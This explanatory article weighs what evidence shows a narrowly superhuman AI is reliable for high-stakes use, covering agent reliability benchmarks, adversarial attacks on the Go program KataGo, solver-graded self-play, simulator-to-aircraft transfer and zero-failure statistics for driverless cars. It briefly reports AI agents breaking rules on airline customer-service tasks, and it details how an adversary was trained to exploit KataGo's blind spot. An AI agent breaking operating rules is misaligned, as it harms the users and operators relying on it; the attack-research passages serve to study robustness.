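# What Evidence Shows That a Narrowly Superhuman AI System Is Reliable Enough for High-Stakes Use

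## What is a narrowly superhuman system, and what would make it reliable?

A narrowly superhuman system is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at one task or in one domain but need not be competent outside it. The first famous examples were game-playing programs. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, passed the best players about two decades later. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence more accurately than the most capable scientists. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists all four tasks as convincing demonstrations of superhuman performance.

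Engineers now build AI systems as specialised as chess programs to drive cars, trade in financial markets and select military targets, where an error can kill people or ruin a firm rather than just lose a game. Before such a system goes into use, somebody has to judge how often it will fail, how badly and under what conditions, and a record of beating humans is not enough to judge any of these.

### Narrow and general capability

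*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, offers a common way to classify AI systems by generality and performance. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. On generality, a narrow system handles one clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. On performance, an "emerging" system matches or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

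In the narrow column, grammar checkers such as Grammarly count as expert. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top Go professionals, count as exceptional. AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish, and AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, which also plays chess and shogi, count as superhuman. A car that could drive itself in all conditions would still be narrow, at the exceptional or superhuman level. In the general column, the chatbots of 2023 count as "emerging", though general models have improved a lot since then.

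Morris and colleagues acknowledge that these placements are approximate. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) uses the same scheme and rates AlphaGo superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. AlphaGo lost one of its five games against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, so either label is defensible.

A system's place on the grid leaves out information that matters more for safety. Morris and colleagues rate what a system can do, and they note that it may do worse in practice. They judged the image generator DALL-E 2 expert in principle but perhaps only competent in use, because most people could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. A percentile also ranks typical results and leaves out the worst one. Experience with human experts is a poor guide to where a machine will fail, because many superhuman systems work quite differently from humans. Go engines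 stronger than any professional have lost to amateurs through blunders that no strong player would make.

### What narrowness gives and takes away

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without a specified failure for a stated amount of use under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that this definition assumes a clear idea of failure, a known pattern of demands and a bounded set of operating conditions. A narrow system can often meet all three requirements. For a Go engine, failure is a lost game, every demand is a position on a 19-by-19 board, and the rules never change. Testers can have it play thousands of games and count the losses.

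Outside games, engineers have to specify the system's operating domain themselves, meaning the conditions (places, weather, speeds, markets, targets) in which it is meant to work. The standard scale of driving automation, from Level 0 to Level 5, depends on this idea. A Level 4 car drives with no human help inside a predefined domain, such as dry freeways in daytime, while a Level 5 car would drive anywhere.

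A narrow task can still take place in an open setting. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, distinguishes "closed worlds", which designers have fully mapped and modelled, from "open worlds", where new obstacles and behaviour keep appearing. Go is a narrow task in a closed world, while driving, trading and combat are narrow tasks in open ones. Restricting a car to dry freeways limits what it can encounter, but its world is still open because something unexpected can happen, such as a mattress falling off a truck.

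When something like that happens, a narrow system has no wider competence to fall back on. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, calls this weakness brittleness, meaning that an algorithm cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. She describes a driverless shuttle that met a tractor-trailer backing slowly towards it. The truck's driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would have, but the shuttle had no rule for the situation and could not reverse, so the two collided. Cummings thought machine learning would lack the reasoning needed to handle such situations for the foreseeable future. That forecast has held up less well than the example, because a system can still fail this way if its designer does not foresee a situation.

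This general problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it encounters in use. Snow over lane markings is a simple example. The National Academies warn that nobody can trust a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, and that this coverage is hard to define. Camera images contain so many pixels that every new image is far from every old one when their raw pixel values are compared. Existing methods also have trouble telling whether an input is familiar. A system may therefore leave the conditions it can handle without any signal, and a written description of its operating domain ("daytime, dry roads") may not match the conditions in which the model works.

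### Capability, reliability and safety

An invented example helps separate three ideas that people often confuse. Suppose human experts get a task wrong 5% of the time and an AI system gets it wrong 1% of the time. Nearly all of these errors are minor and do one unit of harm each. But once in 10,000 uses the system fails disastrously and does 1,000 units of harm, while human experts fail this badly once in a million attempts.

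The system has a fifth of the human error rate, which makes it far more capable by the usual measure, but its expected harm is about twice as high. A minor error counts as 1 unit of harm here, and a disaster as 1,000. Over 10,000 uses, humans make about 500 minor errors and have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, for an expected total of 510 units. The system makes about 100 minor errors and causes one disaster on average, for an expected total of 1,100 units.

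Its reliability depends on how much it is used. The failure rate is the expected number of specified failures per unit of use, such as a mile, an hour, an order or an engagement. Here, the failure rate for disasters is 0.0001 per use. If failures are independent, the chance of getting through *n* uses without a disaster is (1 − 0.0001)*ⁿ*, which is about 90% for 1,000 uses, 37% for 10,000 and less than one in 20,000 for 100,000. A buyer who tries the system 1,000 times will therefore probably see no disasters, even if a company that runs it a million times a day should expect 100 of them daily.

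The National Academies define risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and they call a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. The same failure rate might be acceptable in a program that sorts holiday photos but intolerable in one that steers a bus. A reliable system can therefore be unsafe if its rare failures are severe enough, and an unreliable system can be safe if it just stops and waits whenever it has difficulty.

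The example also shows the difference between average-case performance, which is how well a system does on typical inputs, and worst-case performance, which is how it does on the inputs it handles worst. If one unusual kind of input causes the disasters, the rate of one in 10,000 holds only while that input stays rare. It may become more common when the season changes or when an opponent supplies it on purpose.

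The best engineered systems fail very rarely. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day could expect to wait about 25,000 years for a fatal accident. The National Academies compare a 5% error rate, which is excellent on the image-recognition test ImageNet, with the failure rates below one in a billion that safety standards allow engineers to claim for critical subsystems. They judge the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. The two rates are not directly comparable, because one misread image need not cause a crash and a car's cameras capture each obstacle in many successive frames. But averaging over frames could not plausibly close a gap of about eight orders of magnitude if the system has the same blind spot in every frame.

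### General models in narrow jobs

Companies now also give narrow jobs to general models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model that handles an airline's customer requests does one job, but its broad competence often lets it make sense of requests nobody anticipated. This flexibility means that testers no longer have a fixed task to test. Rabanser and colleagues argue that none of the preconditions of the classical definition of reliability yet holds for general agents, meaning models that act through software tools. An agent may reach the right result by unsafe steps, which makes it unclear what counts as failure. It may encounter any web page or instruction, so the demands on it follow no fixed pattern, and its operating conditions change with the software around it.

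The researchers therefore measured behaviour that safety engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other fields care about. They tested 15 agents built on models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The two sets of tasks were GAIA, which requires web browsing and multi-step reasoning, and the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service simulation. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also rephrased requests, altered data formats and deliberately made tools fail. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results page, gives scores from 0 to 1 on four dimensions.

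| Dimension | What the score reflects | Range across 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, take similar steps and use similar resources | 0.69–0.84 |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, format changes and rephrased requests | 0.84–0.99 |
| Predictability | How closely the agent's stated confidence tracks its successes and failures | 0.43–0.84 |
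| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, weighted by the severity of the breach | 0.77–1.00 |

Accuracy across the agents ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%. Overall reliability, the average of the first three dimensions, ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought small gains in reliability. The two ranges should be compared with care because the scales measure different things. For a task on which an agent succeeds with frequency *p*, the score for consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², which equals 1 whether the agent always succeeds or always fails. The least accurate agent had the fifth-best score for consistent outcomes. Even the agent with the highest overall reliability score failed about a quarter of its tasks, so its reliability in the classical sense was about 75%.

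The researchers deliberately left safety out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. Their safety score can hide failures in the same way. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke a rule on about 6% of the airline tasks, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where 1 is the worst. Multiplying the two and subtracting from one gives a safety score of 0.96, which looks reassuring despite the violations. The sample was only 26 tasks, and another language model did the judging.

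A gap between occasional and consistent success appears on much easier questions too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The paper also estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each variant in a family four times. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 fell from 68.7% on a single try to 18.6%.

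Some of this drop occurs because small error rates compound. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, its single-try rate of 97.8% would have dropped to about 70% when all 16 answers had to be correct. It did better because its errors clustered on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every run, and half from variation between runs. A tester can find a repeatable fault and restrict use of the system around it, but can only estimate the rate of a random one. Even the repeatable faults were hard to anticipate. Among the 12 strongest models, most question families with any failure contained exactly one question that the model got wrong, and it answered the three similar questions correctly every time.

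These figures don't measure everyday failure rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a trial panel had failed it. The study also doesn't show that people are more consistent than the models, because it had no human equivalent of the 16-answer test. Four people each answered one question from every family, once, and were right 90.8% of the time, below the leading models' single-try scores.

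### Cars, trading and weapons

Driverless cars, automated trading and autonomous weapons all involve fairly narrow tasks in open worlds, but they differ in how much evidence anyone can collect about them. Heavy use builds a record quickly, provided that errors are detected. That record predicts future performance less well when an opponent adapts. A human benchmark, the failure rate of humans doing the same task in comparable conditions, provides a comparison for the record. Good benchmarks are scarce, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) identifies the lack of robust human comparisons as a weakness of existing tests even for general AI. Cars do best on most of these points, and Waymo's driverless fleet already has a large public crash record.

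| | Driverless cars | Automated trading | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | A crash, injury or death; a dangerous breach of traffic law | A loss beyond a set limit, a flood of mistaken orders, a disrupted market | An attack on civilians or friendly forces; a missed threat |
| How often the system is used | Constantly, over millions of miles | Constantly in market hours, up to millions of orders a day | Rarely in peacetime, heavily in war |
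| How soon an error shows | At once for a crash, though deaths are too rare to reveal a rate quickly | Within seconds for runaway orders; after months or years for a bad strategy | Sometimes at once, often late or never |
| Whether an opponent adapts | Rarely | Yes, other traders do | Yes, the enemy does |
| Whether a human benchmark exists | Yes, from police reports and insurance claims, with problems of comparison | In part: for returns, much less for disasters | Hardly any that is public |

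## If a system beats every human, why can it still fail badly?

A win over the best humans shows only how well a system does in the situations that arose during the contest. The system may still fail in situations chosen to trip it up, make mistakes that no human is good enough to exploit, or have skills that depend on the simulator in which it learned. Researchers have studied these problems mostly in games and races, where failures do little harm and are easy to count.

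### Average and worst case: the attack on KataGo

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses both to look ahead. Each step of this search is called a "visit", so the number of visits per move measures how much the program calculates. At 4,096 visits per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

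In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for an opponent that could beat KataGo without being good at Go. They froze a copy of KataGo so that it no longer learned, and trained a second program, the adversary, in repeated games against it. The adversary started from random play and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it queried the frozen network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could give the network any position, but they had no access to its inner workings, and the adversary had to follow the normal rules. Because the adversary would have learned little from losing every game, they first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

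The first adversary beat KataGo, when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a much deeper weakness.

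The adversary opens its games badly. In the game that Wang and colleagues describe in most detail, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. Around move 20 the adversary began a small cluster of stones that any good player would consider dead. KataGo's stones surrounded the cluster and eventually formed a closed ring. From move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded that ring. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring and the game with simple moves that someone who had played for a few months might find, but it played elsewhere and lost. In such games KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the adversary captures the ring, often until one move before.

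This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. More calculation by KataGo lowered the win rate, but at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to find a saving move in five positions from which it had gone on to lose, and it chose a losing move in all five.

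The adversary is otherwise a weak player. It played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and ended up at about novice level, and a novice on the research team beat it. A ranking based on average results would put it near the bottom and would not show that it beats the top program.

People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He set up a group for KataGo to surround, encircled the ring of stones KataGo formed around it, and held enough of the rest of the board that capturing the ring decided the game. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and he beat it even after giving it nine free stones at the start. With that advantage, a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack against other leading programs, including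 Leela Zero and FineArt.

Beating KataGo without using the trap remains very hard. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one with a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin lost the first game and won the other two by avoiding fights and playing for territory, as Seoul Shinmun reported in *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026). An amateur who knew the trap could give an earlier version of KataGo a head start of nine stones and still win.

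David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it have trouble judging ring-shaped groups, which are normally very rare. Wang and colleagues tested this with pairs of positions that differed only in the colour of one or two stones. The change opened or closed a ring but left the best moves the same and the score almost unchanged, yet many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two positions very differently. Self-play is a plausible reason the fault survived training, because two players that misjudge rings in the same way don't exploit each other's mistakes.

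### Repairs that worked until the next attack

Such a fault should be easy to repair in Go, because the rules allow few kinds of action, the program is stronger than it needs to be, and people can explain the trap to beginners. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, training new adversaries against each defended program.

Wu had already begun using one of the defences, positional training. Since December 2022 a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, have started from positions that contain rings. The defended program never lost to the original adversary, but after Tseng and colleagues retuned that adversary against it, the adversary won 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. The retuning used 8% as much computing as the defence. Retuned attacks won less often when KataGo searched more deeply,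 but they still worked.

Positional training also left KataGo vulnerable to the unrelated "gift attack", in which it gives away two stones for no benefit and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid recreating an earlier board position. This attack beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already superhuman.

Another defence was a nine-round arms race. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained against. The adversary then found a slightly different ring, and although a human would hardly notice the difference, the defender's training did not carry over well. A fresh adversary, trained outside the arms race with about 5% of the computing used for the final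 defender, beat that defender in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The final defender was also weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games against the original KataGo.

The researchers also suspected that the type of neural network contributed to the weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, while a ring can span half the board. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate any point directly to any other. It won two of three games against professionals, but the attack still beat it. This is slightly weaker evidence about superhuman systems, since the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates the program "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits.

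Tseng and colleagues give these win rates for the strongest cyclic attacks at high levels of search:

| Program under attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after positional training | 4,096 | 75% |
| | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% |
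| | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder but not impractical, and a program that loses 42% of its games to an opponent of roughly novice strength is not robust.

Later work has made some progress. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that alternating convolutional and transformer layers cut the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. The test used small networks trained on human games and 24 recorded games from the original attack, so the attacker could not adapt to the new defender. KataGo's positional training had also looked excellent against the old adversary. KataGo gained a transformer network in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights in *transformers are here better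 analysis for everyone*. Its report covers ordinary games, so it is no evidence either way about traps.

The same caution applies to any system that engineers patch after an accident. Testers have to search the patched system for new failures, because rerunning the accident shows only whether the engineers fixed that failure, not whether they fixed the underlying weakness. In the nine-round arms race, searching for new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences.

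Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard that doesn't require perfection, which they call being "human-robust". A system meets it if there is no moment at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and, without hindsight, reliably do much better. None of the defended Go programs met this standard, because an amateur could escape all of these traps. But the definition relies on an all-knowing observer to choose when the person should step in. A real supervisor would have to spot the moment unaided, while the program showed a 99% chance of winning.

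### Strong play and perfect play

Beating every opponent shows only that a system plays better than those opponents. It may still make mistakes that none of them can exploit. Counting all its mistakes requires a solver, a program that calculates the best move in any position. Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for a solver to handle, but solvers exist for some simpler games.

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used solvers to grade small research agents trained by the AlphaZero method, the combination of self-play and search that KataGo also uses. The agents played Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned corner square loses. The researchers graded 60 complete self-play games for each version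 of the agent, and also tried adding hints from the solver during training.

| Game | Optimal moves, standard training | Perfect games, standard training | Optimal moves, with solver hints | Perfect games, with solver hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 board | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 board | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 100% | 60 of 60 |

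Errors compound over a game, as they did over the 16 answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, which makes the absence of perfect games less surprising. The Connect Four games had about 36 graded moves each. If an agent picks an optimal move 78.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it will play a perfect game about once in 6,000 attempts.

Some of the errors may also have been harmless. The Connect Four solver ranks a quick win above a slow one, so a move that only delays victory can count against the agent. Other errors were serious. In a sample game that the researchers traced move by move, the position swung between won, drawn and lost. In Chomp, the standard agent's first move was wrong in every game on both rectangular boards.

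The study also suggests how self-play may preserve mistakes. In Connect Four, players won from 14% of the positions that the solver had marked as lost for them, because their opponent, a copy of the same agent, failed to take advantage. Training then treats those positions as good. Kong and colleagues have not isolated this as the cause of the errors, but it is consistent with KataGo, where a weakness shared by both players went uncorrected.

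The agent that received hints on the 10 × 11 Chomp board played 60 perfect games out of 60 from the normal starting position. When the researchers started it from positions reached by random moves, it chose an optimal move in only 29 of 35. It was reliable in the positions that its own good play led to but unreliable elsewhere, even though no opponent had designed those positions to trap it.

These results come from two small games and three training runs per agent, and Kong and colleagues warn against generalising from them. The agents played no matches against people, so we can only guess whether they are superhuman, and the study doesn't show that KataGo errs on a fifth of its moves. It does show that an agent can have good results and falling training errors while still making frequent mistakes, which can be detected only if the perfect moves are known.

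Driving, trading and combat have no such answer key. A car that follows too closely makes a mistake on every trip, but it has no crash on its record until the car in front brakes hard. Engineers can write rules for errors they already recognise, such as a minimum following distance. For other errors, they mostly have to wait for a bad outcome, which may happen only when the error coincides with something else.

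### From the simulator to the aircraft

A Go program trains on the same game it later plays, whereas a robot trained in a simulator learns from only a model of the machine and its surroundings.

In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI programs flying simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in the simulator. The contest favoured the program in several ways. It received exact data on the opponent's position, which a real aircraft has to work out from imperfect sensors, and the only weapon was the gun. The program also excelled at head-on attacks at very close range, which pilots avoid in training because of the danger of collision, whereas a collision in the simulator only loses a point.

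DARPA next put AI agents into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other planes. Flights began in December 2022 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The test team reported no major problems at first but found differences between simulated and real flight. DARPA announced in 2024 that the programme had made 21 test flights by September 2023 and had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023, the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and eventually passed within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

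Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch the AI off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. It did not say which side won. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the aircraft in May 2024 while AI controlled it.

The flights are good evidence that skills learned in simulation can transfer to a fighter jet after a lot of engineering, but poor evidence of a low failure rate. There were only 21 flights, and the software kept changing between them, so the early flights didn't test the final version. The safety pilots also make the record harder to interpret, because testers can accept risks with a human ready to take over that they couldn't accept otherwise.

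Drone racing allows much faster progress because a crash destroys a cheap aircraft and hurts nobody. Pilots race small quadcopters through a series of gates at high speed, steering by video from an onboard camera. Swift, a system from the University of Zurich and Intel, learned to race in a simulator. Its designers then flew the real drone and needed less than a minute of flight data to measure where its motion and position estimates differed from the simulator's predictions. They added those errors to the simulator and trained Swift further.

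Swift raced three champion pilots and won 15 of 25 races, as Kaufmann and colleagues reported in the journal *Nature* in 2023. It also set the fastest complete race time by half a second. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and only two came from flying more slowly. Swift was the fastest racer, but it lost nearly a third of its races to crashes. A racing team might accept that many crashes in exchange for speed, but a company delivering parcels over a city could not. Kaufmann and colleagues also note that Swift relied on its surroundings looking much as they had during training, so a change in lighting could make it fail. They add that human pilots can often carry on after a crash, which Swift had not learned to do.

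The human pilots' advantage has narrowed further since then. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won an autonomous racing competition in Abu Dhabi, then beat human pilots, including three former Drone Champions League world champions, in a knockout tournament. It used a single forward-facing camera and reached almost 96 kilometres per hour. This was a public event away from the team's laboratory, so it was a harder test of transfer than Swift's races. However, the gates were still in fixed positions, and a drone can win a knockout by finishing first on the day, even if it would have crashed in the next race.

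### When a contrived failure matters

A sceptic might reasonably object that nobody encounters a carefully built ring of stones by accident. Reliability concerns the conditions in which people use a system, and a fault that never arises in those conditions does no harm. KataGo's history supports this objection. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before they did.

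Suppose, for illustration, that a fatal ring arises once in a million ordinary games. The fault then adds one loss per million games to KataGo's failure rate, which almost any owner could ignore. But KataGo loses more than 90% of its games against a player who knows how to exploit the fault. The program is no worse than before, but its opponent now decides how often the fault arises. Ordinary games therefore provide almost no evidence about how often KataGo would lose to such a player, however many are played.

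When a system has no opponent, the sceptic is mostly right, and each failure should be weighted by how often it occurs naturally. Weather and tumours don't change in order to exploit the weaknesses of a particular forecasting model or scanner. But the frequency has to be the one found in the place and season of use. The Chomp agent began making mistakes when only its starting position changed. Rare faults also add up when thousands of copies of one system share them.

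Driverless cars are near this end of the range, but not at it. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Any passer-by could do this, and nobody could have learned from records of ordinary driving how often it would happen.

In markets and war, opponents have money or lives at stake, which gives them strong reasons to look for a system's weaknesses. The adversary that beat KataGo could query a frozen copy of the network without limit, and neither a trading firm nor an army would give a rival that access. Secrecy gives only partial protection, however. When the researchers ran their adversary unchanged against two other superhuman programs, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games, but human players who had understood the idea adapted it and beat several programs, including closed ones. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be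 unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues, though, consider open-ended applications likely to be harder to protect, since attackers have far more options there than in Go.

The risk then depends largely on how many defeats the owner can withstand. In Go, defending against a known attack takes little effort compared with finding a new one. A trading firm that caps its losses can stop after a bad morning, work out what its rivals exploited and retrain the system. An army can't count on having that chance if the enemy saves its attack for the first day of a war and every weapon of that type has the same fault.

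## How much use without failure does it take to prove a low failure rate?

When nobody is searching for a system's weaknesses, a record of ordinary use is the most direct evidence of how often it fails. Even a record with no failures may be luck, because an unsafe system can sometimes get through a long trial without failing. The trial has to be long enough to make such luck unlikely. To show a low rate of road deaths, that means hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

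### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails at an average rate of *p* per unit of use, and failures are independent. The number of failures in *n* units then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The expected number of failures is *pn*, and the chance of seeing none is e⁻ᵖⁿ.

To claim with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs to see it run without a failure for so many uses that a system failing at rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. The chance that such a system completes *n* uses without a failure is about e⁻ᵖⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *pn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, so *n* is about 3/*p*. A buyer who tries a system 1,000 times without a disaster can therefore claim only that disasters happen less than 3 times in 1,000 uses. Showing that they happen less than once in 10,000 uses takes about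 30,000 uses without a disaster.

The 95% means that a tester who follows the rule has at most a 5% chance of passing a system whose failure rate is above *p*. The probability that a system that passed has a failure rate below *p* also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the trial, so it may not be 95%.

If the system fails once during the trial, the tester needs more uses to support the same claim. The probability that a system failing at rate *p* has at most one failure in *n* uses is e⁻ᵖⁿ(1 + *pn*). This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 4.74, so the required number of uses rises from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*. The tester should also decide in advance how many failures to allow. Someone who plans to allow none, sees one and then extends the trial to 4.7/*p* uses has given the system two chances to pass, which raises the risk of passing a system that fails at rate *p* from 5%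 to about 7.6%.

Good systems often fail this test too. A system with half the claimed maximum failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing 3/*p* units without a failure. Even a system with a tenth of the maximum rate will fail the test about a quarter of the time.

### From 275 million miles to 11 billion

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to driverless cars for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles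 autonomously since 2009.

That distance would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are slightly better takes far longer, because the tester has to tell two similar rates apart. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the true rate of the cars, the number of miles is approximately

*n* = λ₁ × ((1.645 + *z*) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The 1.645 comes from requiring 95% confidence. The value of *z* depends on how likely the trial should be to succeed if the cars really are better. It is 0 for an even chance and 0.842 for an 80% chance. For cars that cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, the formula gives about 5 billion miles for an even chance of success and 11 billion for an 80% chance. The difference between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so smaller improvements take far more miles to prove. An improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles for an 80%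 chance.

Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths:

| What the tester wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
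| The rate is 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They concluded that developers could not prove the safety of their cars by test-driving them before putting them on sale. That conclusion has held up, but companies have since collected far more miles by carrying passengers. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles with no human driver in the car by the end of 2025, according to Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. By the end of June 2026, the total was 271.3 million. At that rate, Waymo covers more than eight times as many miles a year as RAND's imaginary fleet, enough to compare its injury and crash rates with those of human drivers.

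### Why Waymo cannot yet test deaths

Waymo still says it has driven too few miles to detect a statistically significant difference in fatalities. At RAND's benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, with a 5.2% chance of causing none. Even if no Waymo car had been in a fatal crash, the company would have needed about 3.5 million more miles to reach the usual 5% threshold.

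Waymo's record includes a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the crash still counts in the company's comparisons with human drivers. Those comparisons include crashes regardless of fault because the police data behind the human rates do too.

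Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category, and this one may not be the only one. The conclusion is the same either way, because each death raises the mileage that Waymo would need:

| Deaths on the record | Units of use needed | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*p* | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74/*p* | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30/*p* | 578 million |
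| 3 | 7.75/*p* | 711 million |

Waymo's observed rate, one death in 271.3 million miles, is about a third of the human rate. But the 95% upper confidence bound is 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, 60% above the human rate. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would reach 435 million miles around the spring of 2027. If no other death had occurred by then, it could claim with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human rate.

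An inconclusive result doesn't show that a system is dangerous, because even a car that caused 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would have a 45% chance of causing at least one death in 275 million miles.

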